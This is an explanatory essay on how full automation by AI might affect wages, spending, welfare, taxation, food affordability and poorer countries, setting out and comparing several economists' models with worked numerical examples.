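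Suppose the companies in a country sell $100 billion of goods a year and pay $60 billion in wages, which workers spend on food and housing. The companies then replace all their workers with machines that cost almost nothing to run. The owners receive the extra $60 billion and spend it on data centres. Total sales are still $100 billion, but many bakeries close and construction companies buy their land.

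In *What will be scarce?*, Imas says demand would collapse if the people with money already had everything they wanted and the people who still wanted things had no money. In the interview with Patel, he says the economy would shrink only if the owners stopped buying more and also didn't invest what was left over, which he thinks is very unlikely. Patel finds it hard to imagine people who own AGI deciding not to build another data centre.

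The economy probably wouldn't run out of customers, but people without wages could still go hungry while output grew, because other people and companies would buy it. The argument that businesses need customers is stronger against extinction than against starvation. As long as human owners receive the profits, they will spend some of them on food. There is also a little hope for everyone else, because a bakery with no better use for its ovens would sell bread cheaply rather than close. How cheap the bread could get depends on what the land and energy used to make it could earn elsewhere.

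### People and AI as imperfect substitutes

In Barnett's basic model, an AI worker is a perfect substitute for a human one. In *What About The Horses?*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that this is wrong even if AI does every task better than people. Perfect substitutes replace each other at the same rate in every job, so an AI that could do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists would be an imperfect substitute.

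Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which employers change the ratio of two inputs when one becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, and Tabarrok puts it at just under 2 for workers with and without a university degree. He thinks AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for either group, because it differs from people far more than graduates differ from non-graduates.

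If he is right, more AI makes people more productive. Each person who takes over some economics work frees an AI to write software, where its lead is greatest. Tabarrok concedes that wages could still fall, because AI might make the things people produce so plentiful that their prices drop. If a carpenter makes twice as many chairs but the price of a chair falls by three quarters, her income halves. Tabarrok expects this to be outweighed, partly because new technology and more equipment would raise people's output further, whereas horses couldn't use the tractors that replaced them. He also expects people to own the AIs and spend much of the income on things that other people make.

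He describes two ways this could go wrong, both of which he thinks are possible but unlikely. In the first, robots improve while AI's intelligence stalls, so fairly expensive machines of roughly human ability replace many workers without making anyone much richer. In the second, people spend most of their lives in virtual reality and most of their money on status goods that only AI can make there.

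A LessWrong commenter thought *What about the horses* missed the main problem. A human body needs about 100 watts. Suppose an AI runs on 10 watts and is twice as good as the best economist and a thousand times as good as the best programmer. This AI is an imperfect substitute for people, as Tabarrok says. But the power that keeps one economist alive would run ten AIs, which could do the work of twenty economists. Even in economics, where people compare best with the AI, feeding her would be a poor use of energy. She could earn a living only if something other than energy limited the number of AIs, which is the condition Smith and Newman arrived at.

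### Paying for the human touch

Customers often care who provides a good or service, but the arguments above mostly treat them as caring only about the result. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a person is involved, such as nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality. A doctor might let AI handle the paperwork and the diagnosis but still sit with the patient to explain it. If patients will pay extra for that, the job survives even though AI can do every part of it. Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making to cut costs, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

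Imas expects this sector to grow because people buy different things as they get richer. He cites the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical movement of spending from farming to manufacturing to services. Rich households spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education. He and his colleagues have also run experiments in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI was involved. Imas thinks AI involvement makes a work seem easy to copy, even when only one copy exists.

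The experiments show that people value human work more, but not that they would pay enough to support millions of workers. The preference also helps workers only if buyers can tell that a person did the work. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) describes a study in which people thought worse of a message's sender if they learned that AI had written it, but suspected nothing if nobody told them. Makers of handmade goods could similarly lose sales to machine-made copies even if customers preferred handmade ones. This is less of a problem for a nurse or a barista, whom the customer can see, at least until robots look like people.

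Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, contains both a precise version of Imas's hope and some of the best reasons to doubt it. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the amount of human service, and suppose that their satisfaction is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Human service can end up taking nearly all spending even if it can never add more than one unit of satisfaction, while machine-made goods can provide up to ten. Someone who already has plenty of luxury cars and well-cooked food would rather have a concert ticket than more of the same. Market prices follow the value of one more unit, which for machine-made goods is 10e^(−K), where K is the quantity of those goods. Once K is large enough, doubling it cuts this value by more than half, so total spending on machine-made goods falls. If human service stays fixed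 at one unit per person, people spend 9% of their money on it when they have one unit of machine-made goods, 33% when they have four, and 93% when they have eight.

Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share of income will probably fall towards zero. The formula holds the list of machine-made goods fixed, but technology keeps adding to it. In the interview with Patel, he imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who knew only horses, yogurt and yurts. That economist might have predicted that people would eventually have enough of all three and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many more things to buy, and spending on singers stayed negligible. Imas replies that human services include far more than performers, and counts nearly 50 million Americans who work in education, care, hospitality and similar fields. He says he is predicting only that labour's total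 share will remain substantial, not that it will hold up, and that his argument suits rich countries better than poor ones.

Another obstacle is that human services take up the customer's time. Someone who spends an evening at a human concert can't spend it on entertainment made by AI. Forethought argues that if the AI entertainment is good enough, people won't go to the concert even with a free ticket. Human services could then lose all their value, and wages could fall to zero.

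The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, takes Trammell's doubts seriously but thinks labour's share is unlikely to reach zero. Suppose 85% of spending goes to things that involve no human labour, and 15% goes to things like elder care and surgery, where people's work makes up at least 30% of the value. Labour's share would then be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. It is around 60% today, so the economy would have to be about 13 times larger for total wages to match today's. That would take about 27 years at the 10% annual growth Smith mentions. But Albrecht's 15% is an assumption, and Trammell warns that a few star entertainers might collect most of whatever labour still earns.

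The number of jobs in services performed by people also depends on how many customers can afford them. Suppose 1% of people own all the machines and nobody else has any income. For everyone else to have a full-time job, each owner would have to buy the services of 99 people, and keep buying them even when AI offered something better or cheaper. If most people owned a share of the machines, there would be far more customers for human nurses, teachers and musicians. But most people would then already have an income and wouldn't need the work to survive.

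## The case that people could live well without wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people richer even if wages collapsed, because people also get income from investments, rent, pensions and welfare payments. Wages are a good guide to living standards today only because most people get most of their income from work. The three men run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join them. They have an interest in the conclusion, so it needs checking against other people's numbers.

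Barnett and colleagues' main historical precedent is child labour. Children in farming societies started helping at about five, because their families couldn't afford to let them be idle. As machines such as the reaper and the power loom made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and governments opened schools and banned child labour. Barnett and colleagues think adults could stop working too, and that future laws might treat human labour as superfluous or even inhumane. But children could stop working because their parents earned enough to feed them. Under full automation the parents would have no wages either, so someone else would have to support the family.

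Barnett and colleagues expect much of the money to come from governments. Developed countries now spend between 15% and 35% of GDP on pensions, health care and other social support, up from less than 10% in the early twentieth century. They compare the future to present-day Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, and citizens get a minimum pension worth over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. After full automation, they write, humanity would be in the citizens' position, with thousands of robots per person in place of the migrants.

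Qatar is an awkward example, though, because most of its welfare benefits go only to citizens. To live as Qatari citizens do, people without wages would need to own some of the robots or belong to a state that could tax those robots.

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they calculate, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. With roughly 270 million adults, this would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than today's US output of around $30 trillion but about 13% of an output ten times larger. It would be harder to make tax revenue keep pace with output, because governments now raise so much of that revenue from wages.

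They also concede that people who own almost nothing before full automation may "perhaps even starve". They call this risk quite small, but only for citizens of high-income democracies, and fewer than one in five people live in a high-income country, democratic or not.

### Where the money would come from

People can live on investments indefinitely if a year's return covers a year's spending. Someone who spends $5,000 a year needs $100,000 if investments return 5%. Full automation could lower that amount, because machines that build more machines would make the economy grow much faster. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes one scenario in which the economy grows by 18% a year. If investments returned as much, about $28,000 would be enough.

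Someone who had only $10,000 and no other income would still run out of money in the third year. If they could leave the $10,000 alone for ten years, it would grow to more than $50,000. A small investment could therefore make someone comfortable, as Barnett and colleagues say, but only if they had something else to live on in the meantime. The investment would also need to rise with the profits from automation. A share in a fund that owns every large company would do so, but a house in a town that had lost its employers might not. They would also have to keep the investment, and in his earlier essay on wages, Barnett didn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

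Anyone without investments would depend mostly on payments funded by taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show that as wages shrink towards zero as a share of output, so does the most a wage tax can raise. They think governments would have to rely mainly on taxing consumption instead. In their model, the government pays everyone an equal share of the money.

Suppose one person in a town owns all the machines and spends $1.2 million a year, while nine others have no income. With a 20% sales tax, $1 million of her spending pays for goods and $200,000 goes to the government, which can give each of the ten people $20,000. The other nine also pay tax when they spend their share, but they get far more than they pay.

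The sales tax works as long as the owner spends her money on herself. Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AGI systems use more and more resources for purposes other than human consumption, like the mines and robot factories in Critch and Krueger's closed loop. A sales tax would raise little in that economy, so the government would have to tax the machines.

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AGI capital to a harvest, because if the government takes too much now, there will be fewer machines to tax later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4%. If the machines were worth $100 trillion and their value grew by 10% a year, a 4% tax would raise $4 trillion in the first year and still leave the total growing by about 6%.

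They also favour heavy taxes on economic rents, which are returns above what it takes to get someone to invest. Undeveloped land is a good example, because taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. Such taxes could help with rising prices. If data centres bid up the price of wheat fields, a tax on land values would raise more money just as people needed more to buy food.

Governments could also tax AI services. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and a government could tax each token that a consumer buys. Korinek and Lockwood think such a tax would work much like a sales tax, as long as businesses didn't have to pay it. They would tax robots and computing hardware only in an economy dominated by AGI, because taxing them earlier would discourage investment. Korinek is an unpaid member of the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input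 into the analysis.

Governments could also buy shares in companies before wages collapse. Suppose a country of 10 million people produces $500 billion a year, of which $200 billion is profit. A public wealth fund that owned a tenth of every company would be entitled to $20 billion, or $2,000 per person. If full automation raised output tenfold and nearly all of it became profit, the same shares would earn about $500 billion, or $50,000 per person, although companies would probably reinvest some of that. The fund would therefore pay the most when people most needed the money, and if AI disappointed, it would still own its shares.

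Korinek and Lockwood recommend preparing in this way because nobody knows how AI will develop. They discuss two similar proposals. Universal basic capital would spread ownership of AI companies widely. Under a windfall clause, an AI company would voluntarily promise to share any exceptionally large profits. People could count on that money only if the promise was binding and the company made the profits.

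### The cost of feeding everyone

The cheapest way to get enough calories is to eat only the least expensive local starchy food, such as rice or maize flour. The World Bank's *Food Prices for Nutrition DataHub* bases its estimates on 2,330 kilocalories a day. This diet lacks many essential nutrients, so it measures only bare survival. It cost an average of $0.95 a day in 2021, the latest year with data, according to Our World in Data's *Almost three billion people cannot afford a healthy diet* (2021). The figure is in international dollars, which adjust for purchasing power, so one buys about as much anywhere as a US dollar buys in the United States.

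The world has about 8.3 billion people, so feeding all of them this way would cost about $2.9 trillion a year. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2021 at $157 trillion, also adjusted for purchasing power. Its growth figures imply that output reached about $180 trillion by 2025, in 2021 prices. Enough calories for everyone would therefore cost about 1.6% of world output.

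A healthy diet costs much more. The World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026) gives an average of $4.28 per person per day in 2025. Providing it for everyone would cost about $13 trillion a year, or 6.2% of the $210 trillion the world produced in 2025 at that year's prices. The table shows how these shares would fall if the economy grew while population and the relative price of food stayed the same.

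| Diet for everyone | Share of output today | If output doubles | If output grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough calories | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| Healthy diet | 6.2% | 3.1% | 0.6% |

People also need water, fuel and somewhere to live, so keeping everyone alive would cost more than feeding them. Korinek thinks food, energy and housing may also become more expensive relative to computers and robots. But if output rose tenfold, food would have to become about 60 times more expensive relative to other goods before basic calories for everyone cost a tenth of total output.

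Even private charity could, in principle, pay for everyone's basic calories. The richest 0.001%, a little under 60,000 people, own almost €1 billion each on average, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). A 5% return on their combined wealth would be a little under €3 trillion a year, which is roughly what those calories would cost. But these donors could stop giving at any time. Barnett thinks both charity and welfare would be more dependable if people succeeded in aligning AI with human well-being.

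But people go hungry today even though the world can clearly afford to feed far more of them. About 645 million people faced hunger in 2025, according to the UN figures in Food and Drink Technology's *Global hunger falls but cost of healthy diets remains a challenge* (2026). Buying a basic diet for all of them would cost about $220 billion a year, or 0.12% of world output. The real cost would be higher, because many live in places that are hard to reach or at war.

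Economic growth has greatly reduced hunger. Our World in Data cites an estimate that two centuries ago, about three-quarters of people couldn't afford a tiny space to live, some heating and enough food to avoid malnutrition. Growth has helped largely by letting people earn more or grow more food. After full automation, growth would no longer raise wages, so those without property would benefit only if someone gave them part of the new wealth.

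### How many people have savings or benefits?

Most people would have very little to invest. The poorer half of the world owns only 2% of all wealth, while the richest tenth owns three-quarters, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. Bloomberg puts the average for someone in the poorer half at about €6,500, and many people own less. A 5% return on €6,500 would be less than €1 a day, and an 18% return would be about €3. But much of what poor people own is their home, land or animals, which wouldn't earn them a share of AI companies' profits.

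Government benefits wouldn't reach everyone either. The *World Social Protection Report 2024–26*, from the UN's International Labour Organization, estimates that 3.8 billion people have no social protection. The other 52.4% of the world's people have at least one benefit, but it may not be enough to live on. Worldwide, only 16.7% of unemployed people receive unemployment payments. The share is 56.1% in high-income countries and 0.2% in low-income countries.

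More people are gaining social protection, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. In 2015, only 42.8% of people had at least one benefit. The ILO calculates that at this rate everyone would have one by 2073, which could be too late if wages collapsed within 20 years.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the rich couldn't stop governments from sharing the wealth. They reason that if the rich had that much power, they would already have abolished progressive income taxes and cut welfare, which is often the largest item in government budgets. Barnett and colleagues add that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. The World Inequality Lab's figures partly support their argument, since taxes and benefits reduce income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania.

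But the World Inequality Lab also finds that billionaires and people with over 100 million pay a smaller share of their income in tax than most households that earn far less. Although the rich haven't been able to stop redistribution, many of the very richest have avoided paying their share of it. Such avoidance would matter much more after full automation, when most income would go to owners.

### Countries that own no AI

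The optimistic case is weakest for poorer countries. The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese, while many poorer countries rely on selling their people's labour, for instance by sewing clothes for export. If robots in the United States could sew shirts more cheaply than workers in Bangladesh, those workers would lose their wages, their government would lose the taxes on those wages, and the country would have less foreign money to pay for imported food and fuel. The profits would go to the robots' owners, who might spend nothing in Bangladesh, so a sales tax there wouldn't reach them.

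The poorest countries could do little about this by themselves. Low-income countries spend 0.8% of their GDP on social protection, excluding health, compared with 16.2% in high-income countries. The ILO estimates that giving their people basic security, including essential health care, would cost another $308.5 billion a year, or 52.3% of their GDP. Average income is already about €10 a day in Sub-Saharan Africa, compared with €125 in North America and Oceania, after adjusting for prices. The World Bank finds that 954 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa can't afford a healthy diet. The number rose by 13 million there in 2025 and fell in every other region.

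Poor countries would have some advantages. People who already live mainly on food they grow themselves would lose less if wages collapsed. Korinek expects machines to become plentiful while land and raw materials remain limited, so countries with minerals or good land might also earn more. A country with large copper deposits could tax the companies that mined them. But most people in poor countries don't own mines, and a crowded country with few natural resources would have little to sell.

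Richer countries could help at a small cost to themselves. The ILO's $308.5 billion is about 0.3% of world output at market exchange rates. The World Inequality Lab estimates that a global minimum tax on people with fortunes over 100 million could raise between 0.45% and 1.11% of world output, so even the lowest estimated revenue would cover the gap. Governments would have to agree on the tax, deal with countries that tried to attract the rich by refusing to join, and send much of the money abroad.

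Full automation would make the necessary sacrifice even smaller. Korinek argues that a "small sliver" of the growing output could compensate workers for their lost wages and leave everyone better off, though he warns that politics could get in the way. If world output grew tenfold, sharing 1% of it equally would give everyone about $7 a day at today's prices, more than a healthy diet costs now, and leave the owners with the other 99%.

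However, Barnett and colleagues describe richer countries becoming more generous to their own people. Between countries, more money currently flows from poorer to richer. The World Inequality Lab estimates that about 1% of world GDP moves this way each year through investment income and interest payments, roughly three times as much as development aid. If this continued after full automation, a famine could kill huge numbers of people in countries without AI while people elsewhere lived in great comfort.

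Poor countries could depend less on other countries' generosity by owning shares in foreign AI companies. Bangladesh would then be entitled to dividends from the companies whose robots replaced its garment workers, and wouldn't have to persuade Americans to fund its welfare system. But it would have to buy the shares while its people still had wages to tax, and the countries that most need the income would have the most trouble affording the shares.

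## Would full automation lower wages?

The further people's wages fell, the more they would need dividends, benefits or foreign aid. If machines could do every job, wages would collapse in some economists' models and stay flat or even rise in others. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what workers need besides their own labour, such as tools, land and computing power.

Barnett uses a standard formula for a country's output:

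Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. If a is 0.6, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. Barnett counts AI workers as part of L. The wage is the marginal product of labour, which in this formula is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as labour grows, unless capital or technology grows too.

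Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AI multiplies the labour force by ten while capital stays the same. Ten to the power of −0.4 is about 0.4, so a wage of $100 a day falls to about $40. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to $100. Better technology could also restore it, but A would have to rise to about two and a half times its original level.

Barnett thinks AI workers might multiply much faster than the equipment they need. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take an enormous amount of planning and a slow permitting process. But AI could also help build railways and do research, so he thinks wages might hold up or even rise for many years after AGI arrives.

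Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because land and some other inputs are fixed. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.1, which leaves 0.54 for labour and 0.36 for capital. If labour and capital both grow tenfold on the same land, a wage of $100 falls to $79. If they grow a thousandfold, it falls to $50. Technology could make up for this only while it kept improving, and he argues that it can't improve forever. Even 1% annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

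When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve, labour becomes scarcer, and wages rise again. Barnett points out that AGI would remove this protection. Companies would keep adding AI workers as long as each one produced enough to cover its running costs. If running an AI worker costs less than feeding a person, wages can settle at a level that covers the AI's running costs but is too low for a person to survive on.

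Barnett's odds of wages falling below subsistence are personal guesses, which also allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people. The formula gives no probabilities. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, cites Barnett for the claim that "economic models suggest" a chance of roughly 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century.

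### Why new technology usually raises wages

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) is much more hopeful. It finds that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage, and that it raises the average wage if machines and other investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to in the data. These results mainly assume constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate.

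Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the central idea to a 1965 book by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and explains his simpler version, in which the economy makes only one good. In a competitive market, the good's price just covers the cost of the labour and capital used to make it. Suppose a batch sells for $100 and takes five hours of labour and $50 of capital. At 10% interest, the capital costs $55, which leaves $45 for labour, or $9 an hour.

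Now somebody invents a method that needs $80 of capital but only one hour of labour. At the old wage, a batch would cost $88 for capital and $9 for labour, a total of $97, so companies switch to the new method. They then compete for workers until the extra profit is gone. The capital still costs $88, so the wage rises to $12 an hour, even though each batch needs a fifth as much labour. The gains go to the workers because lenders still get 10%.

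Simon saw that this could go wrong if a new method needs much more capital, because capital may then become scarce and the interest rate may rise sharply. Full automation makes this far more likely, as extending the example shows. Suppose robots can turn $80 of capital into a $100 batch with no labour. Anyone who invests in robots earns 25%, so nobody will lend to an employer of people for less. At 25% interest, the one-hour method costs $100 in capital alone, which leaves nothing for wages. People can still work with the original method, whose capital now costs $62.50, but they earn only $7.50 an hour. If the robots improve until a batch needs just $50 of capital, investors earn 100% and the original method leaves nothing for wages either.

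Higher savings wouldn't bring the interest rate back down, because in this example robots can absorb any amount of capital at the same return. In a comment on the post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned the result in their own model by making the supply of capital respond less readily to demand.

Caselli and Manning discuss some of these exceptions in an earlier version of their article. They note that wages can fall if the interest rate rises, or if technology helps companies raise prices further above their costs. Wages can also fall if something other than labour becomes scarce. If robots needed a rare metal, for instance, the metal's owners might take the gains. Even when the average wage rises, most workers could lose, and some might be unable to find work at any wage.

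Caselli and Manning's method barely covers the case that matters most for AGI, in which every worker's wage is zero. They consider this case in the online appendix and say that their analysis isn't well suited to it. In their model, all prices are then zero too, which they call "total abundance". In the robot example, though, wages can reach zero while a batch still costs $100, because capital remains scarce.

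### When better machines raise or lower wages

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell works out how full automation would affect wages under different assumptions. He finds that the effect depends largely on returns to scale and on how closely machines resemble workers.

Suppose first that machines can replace people but the two still make each other a little more productive. With technology set at 1, Trammell's example is:

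Y = (√K + √L)²

With one unit of labour, the wage is 1 + √K. If capital (K) grows from 1 to 100, the wage rises from 2 to 11. Output rises from 4 to 121, so labour's share falls from 50% to 9%. Workers earn more than five times as much, even though the machines could make 100 of the 121 units without them.

Now suppose a machine is exactly like an extra worker, and that returns to scale are decreasing because everyone has to share the same natural resources:

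Y = √(K + L)

With K machines and L people, the wage is 1 divided by 2√(K + L). With one person and no machines, it is 0.5. With one person and 99 machines, it is 0.05, because one more worker adds very little output when there are already so many. The table gives Trammell's results for the other combinations, which assume that capital is plentiful and of one kind.

| Returns to scale | Machines still make people somewhat more productive | Machines replace people perfectly |
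|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

If returns to scale are constant and machines can replace people perfectly, the effect on wages depends largely on how much capital it takes to make a robot. Suppose the wage is half the square root of the equipment each worker has. With 25 units of equipment per worker, the wage is 2.5. If a robot takes 100 units to build, companies don't build any at first, because the 100 units are worth more to them as equipment for workers. They keep adding equipment until each worker has 100 units and the wage is 5. After that they add robots and equipment together, and the wage stays at 5. But if a robot takes only 4 units to build, companies turn equipment into robots until each worker, human or robot, has 4 units, and the wage falls from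 2.5 to 1.

Trammell thinks non-economists are often mistaken to expect that no one would pay them a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. They would be right to worry if robots entered only their industry, since many robots would lower the price of whatever it made. But if robots enter every industry, a kilowatt-hour can produce a lot of valuable goods, so electricity becomes expensive. The owners of power plants get rich, but workers don't have to get poorer. Wages would fall across the whole economy in this way only if returns to scale were decreasing. Trammell thinks they are currently close to constant, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources.

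Economists, he says, are more likely to assume that wages must rise as long as returns are constant and capital makes people at least a little more productive. They forget that there are different kinds of capital, and that owners can move their money from one kind to another. In Trammell's example, one sector uses only machines and the other uses both machines and people. With the exponents in the second sector set at one half, output is:

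Y = A(1 − z)K + √(zK × L)

A is now the productivity of the robot sector, and z is the share of capital that people work with. Owners divide their capital so that the last unit earns the same in both sectors. With one unit of labour and plenty of capital, the wage is 1/(4A). If A rises from 1 to 10, the wage falls from 0.25 to 0.025. People are as skilled as before, but they have only a hundredth of the equipment, because owners have moved the rest to the robot sector, where it earns more. As with the rising interest rate in the workshop example, people lose the tools that made their work valuable.

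Better technology for human workers could offset the loss, but in this example it would have to improve as fast as the robot sector to keep wages steady. If the exponent on capital were 0.4, as in the first example from Barnett's formula, it would have to improve about two-thirds as fast. So wages could depend on whether engineers put more effort into tools for people or into machines that work alone.

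Trammell shows that if people can't switch occupations, full automation can raise wages for workers whose skills complement machines and lower them for everyone else. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages are almost exactly the ones in his own essay. Barnett thinks these conditions are fairly plausible in the long run, while Trammell doesn't say in his post how likely they are.

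### Automation and investment

Trammell mostly compares economies before and after full automation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years in between. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do each one. Walking on two legs over rough ground, for example, takes far more compute than adding up a spreadsheet. As computers improve, machines take over harder and harder tasks.

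Each step of automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding workers whose tasks have been automated into the tasks that remain. The productivity effect is larger at first, but the crowding effect later outweighs it. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and different tasks depend strongly on one another. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Rising wages early in automation therefore don't show that further automation will benefit workers.

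Investment pushes wages up, because people's remaining tasks become more valuable when more machines do everything else. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. The effect on wages also depends on whether people ever run out of tasks. The brain has limited computing power, which suggests that there is a hardest human task and that machines will eventually be able to do it. Or some work may always remain, perhaps because society reserves certain jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh simulate four possibilities.

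| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Keep rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| AGI in 5 years | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly at first, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

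Korinek and Suh's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4. At full automation the wage is 0.5, about 36% of that. Someone earning $60,000 a year would end up with about $21,000. This would be a terrible loss, especially as the economy would by then be growing by 18% a year, but $21,000 is far more than it costs to stay alive at today's prices.

These simulations don't contradict Caselli and Manning as much as they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's model too, automation keeps raising wages as long as only people can do some tasks and capital grows fast enough to hold the interest rate steady. Wages drop suddenly when machines can do the last task, but by then the interest rate is no longer steady. The starting values imply that capital earns about 16% a year before depreciation, and at full automation it earns 50%.

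Trammell objects to how Korinek and Suh calculate where wages would settle. As he describes it, they fit a formula with two adjustable numbers to today's economy. One number sets how easily capital can replace labour, and the other helps to set how much each contributes to output. They then raise the first to its maximum and leave the second unchanged. But economics gives no reason to expect the second to stay the same in such a different world. Holding the difference between the two numbers constant would be equally reasonable and would give a different wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for their choice. The objection undermines any precise forecast of how low wages would go, including the $21,000 figure, but not the broader point that wages depend on a race between automation and investment.

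Korinek and Suh also show that scarce natural resources could matter more than their present share of the economy suggests. They add an input that can't grow, such as minerals, and give it 10% of total income. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks can always be done only by people. In other versions of the model, automating research raises wages along with all other incomes, and reserving enough jobs for people can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers, though society would give up more and more output to do it.

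### Wages and the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) expects wages to settle at the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, much as the price of compute limits the doctor's fee in Smith's example. He assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale, and a supply of compute that grows without limit. He also assumes that machines can do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

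That includes work that seems to require a human touch. Restrepo asks readers to imagine an AI that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human therapist, though it might be too expensive to be practical.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, or becomes ever more valuable. If AI made more and more of everything else while only people grew food, food would hold the economy back. AI therefore eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but that doesn't make it well paid, because companies would automate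 it if it paid more than the cost of the necessary compute.

The labour share therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform fewer than 10^28. He also cites an estimate that total compute might one day reach 10^54. If pay were proportional to computing power, all human workers together would receive less than one part in 10^26 of total income.

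Yet Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose workers produced and earned an average of $200 a day before AGI, and $150 after it. A thousand of them could move to a town without AI, work in the old way and produce $200 a day each. The rest of the economy would lose only $150 a day for each worker who left. Somebody could profit by setting up such towns, and competition for workers would bring the average wage back up to $200.

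The argument works only if the town needs nothing but people. Restrepo acknowledges that if the town also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and even land, and that total income from wages and these resources would still rise. That helps people who own land, but a farm labourer who owns none could still be worse off. The town would also need tools, and Restrepo's model includes none apart from compute. If investing in robots returns 25%, the townspeople have to pay 25% to finance their ploughs and looms. His result also concerns workers as a group, so some could lose a great deal while others gained.

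In Restrepo's model, compute keeps some value no matter how much of it there is. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, describes how it could lose all its value. He treats work as a supply of problems to solve. While there are more problems than computers can handle, compute is expensive and people earn money by reducing the amount needed. If there is more compute than the problems require, some sits idle and the price of compute falls to zero. Workers who know less than the AI then lose their jobs, and much of the income goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a company that has the customers.

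Garicano thinks this would happen only if AI could work without any human involvement, there was more compute than work for it to do, and finding new work was too expensive. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of those it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. Somebody first has to specify the problem, gather the data and arrange to check the answer. If this costs $30, companies keep creating new problems until compute is scarce again, and each attempt leaves $50 to pay for compute. If it costs $90, they stop. Garicano suggests governments could help protect wages by lowering these costs, for instance with clearer rules on liability and access to data. However, his model doesn't explain why AGI couldn't do the preparation too, which might make new problems cheap enough to keep compute scarce.

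### What theory leaves to the facts

In all the models of full automation described here, people's share of total income becomes small if machines multiply without limit, but wages themselves may rise or fall. Machines being better and cheaper at everything doesn't by itself mean that people will earn starvation wages. Technology has long raised wages, but that may be partly because machines always needed someone to work with them, so this history doesn't show that people are safe.

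People can, however, use theory to choose which prices to watch. If interest rates rose and stayed high because returns on robots were so high, employers would have less money to spend on tools for human workers. If a growing share of income went to the owners of land, energy and minerals, returns to scale would probably be decreasing, as in Barnett's long-run argument. If the price of renting compute fell steeply, people could charge less for work that AI can also do, unless each job came to need much more compute.

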